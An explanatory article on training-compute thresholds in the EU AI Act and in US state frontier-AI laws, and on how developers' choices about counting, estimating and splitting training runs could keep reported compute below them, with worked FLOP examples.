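# Gaming of compute reporting thresholds by AI developers

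## What a training-compute threshold is and what crossing it triggers

A training-compute threshold is a figure, set in a law or official guideline, for the amount of computation used to train an AI model. A developer whose model exceeds the figure takes on extra duties, such as telling a regulator that the model exists, testing it for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such thresholds, and the US federal government had one from October 2023 to January 2025. Lawmakers wanted to reach the few models capable enough to cause large-scale harm, and they used computation as a proxy for capability because they had no direct measure that worked before a model was finished.

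Because a training-compute threshold determines which developers bear the duties, it also gives them a reason to stay just under it. Whether they can do that and still build an equally capable model depends largely on what counts toward the threshold.

### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed during training. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference between this total and a machine's speed with the Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, which comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP over a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 A100s running for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten times as many to reach 10^26. Real training runs need more,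 because chips never work at full speed throughout.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. The model is a vast set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and the data are split into short pieces called tokens. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on narrower material or uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Pretraining has usually taken most of the compute. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute in the usual case and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, though developers have since used much more compute for reinforcement learning. Post-training can nevertheless improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Experts disagree about whether a threshold should include it.

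For most language models a developer can estimate the total with one line of arithmetic, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards from the model's error to correct the parameters, which costs about four more operations for each. The formula suits "dense" models, in which every parameter helps to process every token.

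Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under half of the 10^26 usual in American laws. By the same formula, a model of this size passes the EU threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through its pretraining. It would need about 41 trillion tokens to pass the American threshold.

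Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can have a higher compute total than a larger one. One of the Commission's worked examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, for a total of 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but 3.3 trillion tokens, for a total of 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Developers can also calculate training compute from hardware use. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the chips achieved. The European Commission calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, assuming they ran at 50% of peak. This calculation doesn't require knowledge of the model's design, so someone with only a data centre's records could in principle do it too.

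### Why lawmakers chose compute

Training compute is used as a threshold partly because it is linked to capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its parameters, data and training compute grow together, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have greater potential for harm. But compute predicts error more reliably than it predicts what a model can do in practice. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, describes arithmetic tests that OpenAI ran while developing its model GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero, but scores jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The compute figure alone would not have shown where to expect that jump.

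Timing matters as much as correlation, because a regulator can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, whereas a developer has to reserve its chips months ahead. Recital 112, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, relies on this point. Training requires an "upfront allocation of compute resources", so a company can know before training ends whether it will cross the threshold.

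Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company renting out the chips could also confirm how much compute a customer had used without learning how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without naming them. California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, paired its threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of at least $100 million.

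Heim and Koessler add that training compute is hard to circumvent. A developer that uses less of it to stay below the threshold will generally get a weaker model, which poses less of the risk the threshold is meant to control. But they say this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". A developer can keep its model's capability while lowering its counted compute only by changing the method or using computation that the law leaves out of the total.

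Heim and Koessler treat compute as an "imperfect proxy for risk" rather than a measure of danger, and they recommend it as an initial filter. They think a threshold should mainly help regulators identify models that might cause large-scale harm and make companies put enough effort into understanding those models. They would use tests of a model's capabilities to decide which safeguards it needs, and would let regulators lift precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes much the same position.

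Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk and that fixed thresholds may soon be obsolete. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered, or more so. Heim and Koessler answer that thresholds are meant to select models for closer scrutiny, not to determine whether they are dangerous. This is a good defence when harmless models exceed the threshold, since closer scrutiny can clear them. It is weaker when dangerous models fall below the threshold, because if compute is the only trigger, nobody examines those models and the error goes uncorrected. Gaming can cause this second kind of error by keeping models that warrant scrutiny below the threshold.

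### The regimes and their duties

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Regime | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Notify the federal government of training; report security measures and the results of adversarial tests | In force October 2023 to January 2025; revoked |
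| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text (an indicator only) | Technical documentation; copyright policy; public summary of training content | In application since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, cumulative (a presumption) | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | As above; threshold under review |
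| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Report published with each new model; incident reports; for large developers, a published safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations, with the same revenue line | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Signed December 2025, since amended |
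| Illinois SB 315 | Modelled on California's and New York's | Published safety framework; incident reports; independent audits | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027, audits from 2028 |

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from a Washington think tank, finds that its 10^26 threshold remains the reference point for most state bills and that EU negotiators also used the order as a benchmark. Nothing equivalent has replaced the order at federal level, though an order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which companies may give the government access to models before release.

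The EU's two figures differ in legal weight. The 10^23 figure appears only in the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind providers (the Act's term for companies that put a model on the market), and it does not settle whether a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech would not count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and a versatile model below 10^23 still could. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself, which presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and so belongs to the class of models with systemic risk. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the class by other means. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the Act's text as amended to 27 July 2026, still has the original figure.

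In the lower tier, below 10^25, the duties are mostly paperwork, and some of them don't apply to models under a free and open-source licence. Above 10^25, that exemption ends, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The provider also takes on the duties listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which include adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make the model misbehave) and cybersecurity for the model and the machines that hold it.

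These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The compute threshold may also change. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes it as "currently under review", though Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change despite pressure from experts and EU governments.

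*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that the three American states have settled on a common template of public safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by compute alone, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer's duties then depend on its revenue. Frontier developers below the $500 million threshold have lighter duties, though CSIS wrongly treats that threshold as a condition for being covered at all. CSIS also gives the law's start date as January 2027, when the correct date is January 2026. New York's RAISE Act originally had a different design, including a separate rule for models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. The final version dropped that rule and adopted California's criterion.

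Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law whose definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the burden again falls on developers with revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. CSIS, whose analysis stops in June, gives a reporting deadline of 15 days for most incidents, but the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives 72 hours for the law as signed. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring independent audits. The penalties are small compared with the cost of a frontier model, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing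 State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the European one of 10^25, and it covers far fewer models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more lay between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outsiders' estimates, and it is easy to put a model in the wrong range when its developer publishes neither its parameters nor its data. If the estimates are roughly right, most of the world's largest models were then in the EU's upper tier but outside the American laws. Developers had little need to game the rules to stay below 10^26, though many were already well past 10^25.

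### The developer's own figure

All these regimes start from a compute figure that the developer calculates itself. The EU procedure is the most detailed. Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate cumulative training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider notifies the Commission, gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it calculated it. If the estimate is lower, the provider tracks the compute it actually uses, during and after training, and notifies the Commission if the total later reaches the threshold.

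Providers may choose any method of estimation, so long as the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The margin is sensible because nobody can forecast a run of several months exactly, but it matters near the threshold. An estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP lies just under the threshold, and a true total of nearly 1.3 × 10^25 would still be within 30% of that estimate. A provider could therefore honestly estimate that a model falls below the threshold when it exceeds it, at least until its own monitoring showed the error. The European Commission expects providers to record their assumptions and uncertainties, which an investigator could later examine.

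The American regimes also leave the first calculation to the developer. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report their own training plans, and under the state laws a company must determine for itself whether it has trained a frontier model. Checking the developer's calculation is a separate and harder task. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones.

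### Avoidance, evasion and drift

A capable model can end up without the duties meant for it in three ways, and they call for different responses from a regulator.

Avoidance means arranging training so that the model stays below the threshold as the law is worded. Suppose a developer plans a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B and stops pretraining at 4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, with a little room left for post-training. The developer has broken no rule, but its model is weaker than it would have been with more training, much as Heim and Koessler would predict. Regulators should worry about avoidance that reduces the counted operations without reducing capability, and the remedy for that is usually better drafting.

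Evasion means crossing the threshold and hiding it. If the same developer trained on all 15.6 trillion tokens and then reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or reported nothing, it would be in breach however well the law was drafted. An honest mistake within the margin of error is not evasion. To counter evasion, a regulator needs evidence, such as chip records, invoices or an employee's account, and penalties large enough to deter it.

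Threshold drift can put a model below a threshold without anyone deciding to keep it there. As training methods improve, a given level of capability takes less compute, so models that would once have crossed a fixed threshold no longer do. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that pace, a capability that takes 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP today would take 8 × 10^24 in nine months, and a model trained then to have it would fall below the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler expressly decline to call this circumvention, since it comes from the ordinary progress of the field. Dealing with drift requires changing the threshold or adding a second test.

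In practice, avoidance and drift overlap. A developer may adopt a more efficient method mainly to save money and partly to keep its next model under 10^25 FLOP. Its reported compute would be the same whichever reason mattered more.

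## Deciding which computation counts

A developer near a compute threshold can bring its total above or below the threshold without changing its model, by choosing which operations to include. Besides the main training run that produces a large model, developers run trials, abandon failed runs, repeat some calculations to save memory and build smaller models to help train the main one. Where a law sets a threshold but no counting rules, the developer decides which of this work to count, and its choices can change the total by half.

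The EU has the most detailed counting rules. In the annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count toward the 10^25 threshold all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It lists exceptions, which it may revise as technology changes. For the lower figure of 10^23, providers count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters.

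### What goes into the total

Developers abandon some large runs part-way because training becomes unstable or the results disappoint. The European Commission exempts compute that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. An abandoned run seems to fit that description if the developer reuses nothing from it. If the developer restarts from a saved copy of the abandoned model, the compute used to train that copy counts. Whether a large abandoned run counts can therefore depend on whether the developer reused one file, which an outsider would struggle to check. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, also recommends leaving out discarded runs, on the grounds that they advance the field in general more than they advance any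 one model.

Small-scale experiments fall under the same exemption. Developers train small models first to choose settings and predict how the large one will behave. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), an April draft, excluded everything done before the large pretraining run, including test runs and the tuning of settings. In the final version, whether work counts depends instead on how it helped the model. That test is awkward to apply when a program tries thousands of settings and passes the best ones straight to the main run, because it's hard to say that a human learnt anything from the process.

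As a model processes a token during training, it produces intermediate results called activations, which the training program needs again when it works backwards from the error. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and calculate them a second time. Recalculating all of them adds roughly one more forward pass, which raises the total from six operations per parameter per token to about eight. The European Commission lets providers leave out the extra operations. This is sensible because the repetition does not improve the model, but it means that the chips may perform a third more operations than the provider reports.

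Chips can do arithmetic at lower precision by using shorter numbers, and halving the length typically doubles the operations they perform each second. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, whatever its floating-point precision. If operations on shorter numbers counted for less, developers could easily cut their totals with little loss of capability. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

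Whether integer operations count is less settled in the EU, because the AI Act measures its threshold in floating-point operations and the guidelines mention only floating-point precision. Erben and colleagues discuss BitNet, a design that replaces most multiplications with additions and one-bit operations, and suggest that the factor of six in the usual formula might fall as low as 0.16. With that factor, a model with the size and data of Llama 3.1 405B would come to 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. But they derived 0.16 from BitNet's energy savings, and additions are still operations even if they use little energy. They advise counting the operations actually performed, which would give a higher figure.

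A "mixture-of-experts" model processes each token with only a few of its many sub-networks, so most of its parameters are idle at any given step. The April draft accounted for this by defining P, in the formula 6 × P × D, as the number of parameters active in each pass. The final guidelines limit the formula to certain dense models, and the provider of a sparse model has to calculate the operations in each pass directly. Both versions rightly exclude the idle sub-networks, because the chips perform no operations for them. Multiplications by zero are more debatable, since the hardware often performs them even though they cannot affect the result. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count them, but Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters.

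The last choice concerns auxiliary models, which developers build to help train the main one. A reward model, for example, scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. The European Commission exempts the compute used to train such models. It doesn't mention the compute used to run them, which seems to count under the general rule. Teacher models and synthetic data have separate rules. Erben and colleagues would include any computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would therefore count the training of an auxiliary model when it and the main model learn by competing with each other, as in some image generators, while the Commission would exempt it.

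How much this matters depends on the training method. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. A count of parameter updates alone would have missed more than 99% of the computation. By contrast, Erben and colleagues estimate that training Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI, on ranked pairs of answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, including the passes through a reference copy of the model. That is about 0.001% of the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the original model.

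### Two estimates of the same run

The guidelines let a provider estimate its total compute from either hardware use or the model's architecture. The architecture method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, which can be approximated as 6 × P × D.

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, a more detailed count that allows for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% above the short formula's figure. The hardware method depends heavily on utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve, which is usually between 20% and 60% for language models. It also requires the right peak speed. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers but enters the chip's 16-bit peak speed will roughly halve its total.

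Erben and colleagues wanted providers to use both methods and take the geometric mean, so that a large disagreement between the two would alert the regulator. The European Commission let providers choose the method and adopted the 30% margin, which means a model with an estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could actually be over the threshold. The April draft was much stricter about approximations, presuming them valid only if they changed the result by less than 5%.

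The margin allows for uncertainty and doesn't let a provider subtract 30% from a figure it believes is correct. A provider that calculated 8.5 × 10^24 by one method and 1.2 × 10^25 by the other would find it hard to justify reporting the lower figure without a reason to trust that method more. If it had tried only one method, it would have no discrepancy to explain.

### A model on both sides of the threshold

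A hypothetical example illustrates the combined effect of these choices. A developer pretrains a mixture-of-experts model on 14 trillion tokens. The model has 800 billion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for each token. In post-training, the model generates 3 trillion tokens of answers, a reward model with 20 billion parameters scores them, and the developer trains the main model on half a trillion tokens. Training takes six operations per active parameter per token, while a forward pass alone, as in generating or scoring text, takes two.

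| Work | Calculation | FLOP | Under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 100 billion × 14 trillion | 8.40 × 10^24 | Counts |
| Post-training | 6 × 100 billion × 0.5 trillion | 0.30 × 10^24 | Counts |
| Generating answers | 2 × 100 billion × 3 trillion | 0.60 × 10^24 | Counts |
| Scoring answers | 2 × 20 billion × 3 trillion | 0.12 × 10^24 | Not mentioned; seems to count |
| **Narrow total** | | **9.42 × 10^24** | |
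| Training the reward model | 6 × 20 billion × 1 trillion | 0.12 × 10^24 | Exempt |
| 200 small experiments | 200 × 6 × 5 billion × 0.1 trillion | 0.60 × 10^24 | Exempt |
| Abandoned full-size run | 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion | 1.20 × 10^24 | Exempt if nothing is reused |
| Recomputed activations in pretraining | 2 × 100 billion × 14 trillion | 2.80 × 10^24 | Exempt |
| **Broad total** | | **14.14 × 10^24** | |

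The narrow total is 6% below the EU threshold and the broad total is 41% above it. The narrow total would exceed the threshold if it included the small experiments, the abandoned run or the recomputation. Adding only the reward model's training would leave it below. The developer broke no rule by reporting 9.4 × 10^24, because the guidelines exempt everything it left out.

Misreading the rules could produce much larger differences. If the developer used all 800 billion parameters in the formula, pretraining alone would come to 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, eight times the correct figure. If it did a quarter of its pretraining arithmetic with integers and excluded those operations because they aren't "floating point", the narrow total would drop to 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

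The hardware method gives two answers for the same pretraining run, depending on whether recomputation is counted. Suppose 8,000 Nvidia H100s ran for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. At their peak 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second each, they would have performed 2.05 × 10^25 operations. Developers commonly calculate utilisation from the number of tokens processed, which ignores recomputation. Suppose utilisation was 41% on that basis, for a total of 8.4 × 10^24 operations, and about 55% with recomputation included, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. A provider following the guidelines should use the lower figure, but an investigator with only the data centre's records might well arrive at the higher one.

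### When the notification clock starts

Under the final guidelines, the estimate a provider makes before its large pretraining run must also cover post-training. This is stricter than the April draft, which asked for an advance estimate of pretraining compute only. A developer planning 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and 10^24 of post-training now has a planned total of 1.05 × 10^25, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks of making the estimate. Under the draft, it would have had nothing to notify at the outset.

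According to the European Commission, the two-week notification period can start before training ends if the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to cross the threshold. Developers learn this gradually. Erben and colleagues describe a typical project in which the developer has a rough parameter count 3 to 12 months before training, runs scaling experiments 2 to 6 weeks before, and commits its chips to a final plan between a few days and two weeks before. Erben and colleagues recommend treating that last step as the trigger, since by then the estimate is reliable and the developer hasn't yet used most of the compute.

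A developer could try to delay the start of the clock by leaving its post-training budget undecided. The invented developer above can use another 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP before it reaches 10^25, enough to train on a little under a trillion more tokens. Until it approves a plan that uses more than that, it can honestly say that it doesn't expect to cross the threshold. But its duty to monitor compute continues after release, and the clock starts once it knows that further training will take the total over 10^25.

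A provider also gains little by delaying notification. If it fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk anyway and may fine the provider. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. A provider that notifies the Commission but argues that its model poses no systemic risk must comply while the Commission considers the argument.

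### California's shorter definition

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of the European annex. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, gives the threshold as 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

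The law counts integer operations, which closes a gap that remains in the EU text, and it also counts post-training. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a model on which it "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations, so it cannot put off compliance until the total passes that threshold.

The definition leaves open whether to count abandoned runs, small experiments, recomputed activations, multiplications by zero or the training of a reward model. A literal reading would probably include recomputation, because the chips perform it while training the model, but might exclude an abandoned run, which arguably trained a different model. If a developer's work were divided as in the invented example, a narrow count of 6.7 × 10^25 would correspond to a broad count just over 10^26. The law also doesn't prescribe a method of estimation or a margin of error.

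The state also has no obvious way to notice a doubtful count. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's list of what a frontier developer must publish with each new model includes its release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power and instead asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations, beginning by January 2027, so changing the definition will require new legislation.

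### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues think that counting compute narrowly encourages gaming. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, for advising companies to count only the training that leads to the final model and to leave out recomputation and discarded runs. The European Commission has similar exemptions for both. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles instead.

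Casper and colleagues' main principle is to count all the compute and money a developer spends on a project, even if the work wasn't strictly necessary or didn't feed directly into the final model. Otherwise developers could move work into whatever activities the rules exempt. A second principle exempts openly released models and datasets, because their origins are often impossible to trace and anyone can use them. A developer could exploit this exemption by releasing a half-trained model and then continuing to train it without counting the earlier compute. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues would count anything the same developer released recently, for instance within the previous six months.

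They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. This exemption is meant to avoid penalising safety work, but a developer could exploit it by labelling ordinary improvements as safety measures. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor can check. Erben and colleagues reject such exemptions, arguing that safety training is hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. Counting safety training is the safer rule near a threshold, since this training is usually a small part of the total and a developer would have little reason to cut it.

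Under two further principles, developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, such as when they pay to use another company's model, but would have to itemise their estimates and exemptions in their reports. A regulator could then see where a convenient assumption had lowered the total.

The sixth principle is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties. A developer can trade one for the other, for example by paying people to write data, which takes no computation, instead of generating it with a model, which is cheaper but takes a lot. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that exceeded both thresholds, so a developer could have avoided the duties by staying below either one. The seventh principle is regular revision, perhaps every three or six months, to keep up with new methods.

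A practical weakness of the proposal, which Casper and colleagues partly concede, is that a company's basic research may help several models over several years, and no accounting rule can determine exactly how much of it to assign to each. Broad counting therefore replaces some disputes about what to exclude with disputes about how to divide shared work.

### How much research lies outside the final run

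The choice of which computation to count affects a large amount of compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs of released models made up 9.6% of research spending on compute at OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

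The OpenAI figure is for 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on research compute, including roughly $500 million on final runs. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax rest on documents that the companies published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. These gave total research compute spending over 12 months of $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, a range of plausible utilisation rates and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The uncertainty is considerable. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending, and without that model family the company's share falls to about 12%.

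These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of operations would probably be higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often and so tend to yield fewer operations per dollar. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a threshold based on the final run misses most of the computing effort behind a model.

It also makes relabelling harder to detect. Suppose a company uses 10% of its research compute on a final training run and 90% on other research. If it reclassified a fifth of the final run as experiments, its reported training compute would fall by 20%, but its other research compute would appear to grow by only about 2%. A regulator looking at the company's overall compute budget would be unlikely to notice.

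Counting all research would cause a different distortion. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can learn from them what works and skip much of the experimentation. The evidence for this is weak, since MiniMax's higher share fits the pattern and Z.ai's does not. Still, if two companies trained identical models and one had copied the other's methods, a whole-project count would give the copier a much lower total, even though the models posed the same risk. A final-run count would give both the same total. On this point, the European exemption for experiments serves the threshold's purpose better than Casper and colleagues' broader rule, provided the regulator can tell an experiment from part of the final run.

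## Splitting one training effort into several runs

A developer can divide training so that no single run, cloud account or cluster of chips reaches a threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, by analogy with bank customers who split a large payment to stay below the reporting limit. It has two basic forms. In the sequential form, the developer trains a model partway, saves it and continues in a new run, perhaps with another cloud company. In the parallel form, separate clusters train copies of one model at the same time on different data and periodically combine their results.

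Whether splitting helps a developer avoid reporting depends on what the threshold applies to. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) notes that Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report fast-connected clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. A developer could lawfully have avoided that duty by using several smaller clusters. The EU and state thresholds apply to a model and include the computation behind it, wherever it took place. Splitting doesn't reduce that total but makes it harder for an outsider to reconstruct, so a developer that crosses the threshold over several runs and doesn't report it is evading the rule, however small each run is.

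### Three efforts of 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer carries out three training efforts of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each. Each is 10% below the EU threshold, and together they total 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That total is still far below California's threshold of 10^26, so each effort is ten times larger in the last column of the table.

| How the three efforts relate | EU guidelines (3 × 9 × 10^24) | California SB 53 (3 × 9 × 10^25) |
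|---|---|---|
| Successive stages of one model | One model, 2.7 × 10^25: above | One model, 2.7 × 10^26: above |
| One model trained at three sites at once | One model, 2.7 × 10^25: above | One model, 2.7 × 10^26: above |
| Three models merged into one | One model, 2.7 × 10^25: above | Probably one model, but no express rule |
| Three models used together but kept separate | Probably three models: below | Probably three models: below |
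| Three unrelated models | Three models: below | Three models: below |

The first row follows from the EU's account of a model's lifecycle, which the European Commission dates from the start of the large pretraining run. Any later changes to the model by the provider, or by someone acting on its behalf, count as part of the same model. (Other rules apply when an independent company modifies it.) The developer in the example therefore crosses the threshold about a ninth of the way through the second effort, after 10^24 FLOP of training in that effort.

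Under the annex to the guidelines, if a new model starts from existing weights (the trained values of a model's parameters), the compute that produced those weights counts toward the new model's total. A provider therefore cannot exclude that compute by arguing that its second effort was a new large pretraining run and so began a new model.

In parallel training, the compute from all three clusters counts toward one total because it all contributes to the parameters of one model. Under both the guidelines and SB 53, it doesn't matter where the chips are or whose account paid for them.

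Merging means combining the weights of several trained models into one set, for instance by averaging them. The European Commission counts the compute behind all the weights that go into the result, so merging three models that are each below the threshold can produce one well above it. In practice, merging works best when the models share a starting point, and the compute spent on that common base counts only once. If a developer spent 6 × 10^24 FLOP on the base and then 3 × 10^24 on each of three branches, each branch would have 9 × 10^24 FLOP behind it, and the merged model would have 1.5 × 10^25.

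The guidelines are less clear about branches that the developer never merges. Under the guidelines, later work on a pretrained model does not create new models, which suggests that the three branches are one model with a total of 1.5 × 10^25. But the general rule counts compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and training one branch contributes nothing to the other two. On that reading, each branch stays at 9 × 10^24. A company that sells separate versions of one base model for coding, medicine and law could adopt the second reading in good faith.

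A developer can also offer three separate models through one service, with a small program that sends each question to the most suitable model. The annex covers combined weights and doesn't mention this arrangement, so the developer could probably treat them as three models below the threshold. Splitting the training in this way would be avoidance. It would also reduce capability, since each model would be trained with only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although three specialists might do well in their own fields. If the models proved unusually capable, the Commission could still designate them.

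California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original run together with later material changes that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". That wording easily covers a second or third stage of training. It fits a merged model less well, because such a model has three original runs instead of one, and the merging itself takes almost no computation. The state could answer that the list isn't exhaustive, because it only gives things the total "shall include", and that the merged model gets its abilities from all three runs. That seems the better reading, but a developer would have an argument against it.

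### What splitting costs

Seferis and Fist call sequential splitting the most straightforward and economical form of splitting, because the technical side of the training hardly changes. Developers routinely save partly trained models in case of hardware failure. To continue training elsewhere, they have to move the saved model and set up the software again. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

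Parallel splitting has traditionally been much harder. In standard training, copies of a model process different batches of data, then exchange their corrections before any copy starts the next batch. Each exchange involves roughly as much data as the model itself contains. Data centres have special high-speed cables for these exchanges, which would take far longer over the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, whose training took about 235,000 updates. Over a typical home connection, each exchange would take about eight days, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

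Researchers have since cut the amount of communication sharply. The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps without contacting the others, then shares only the net change in its parameters since the last exchange. The system averages the changes from all sites, updates the common model and sends it back to them. This reduces the number of exchanges by a factor of H. In the original experiments, H went as high as 500 with only a small loss in performance. Later methods also compress what the sites send.

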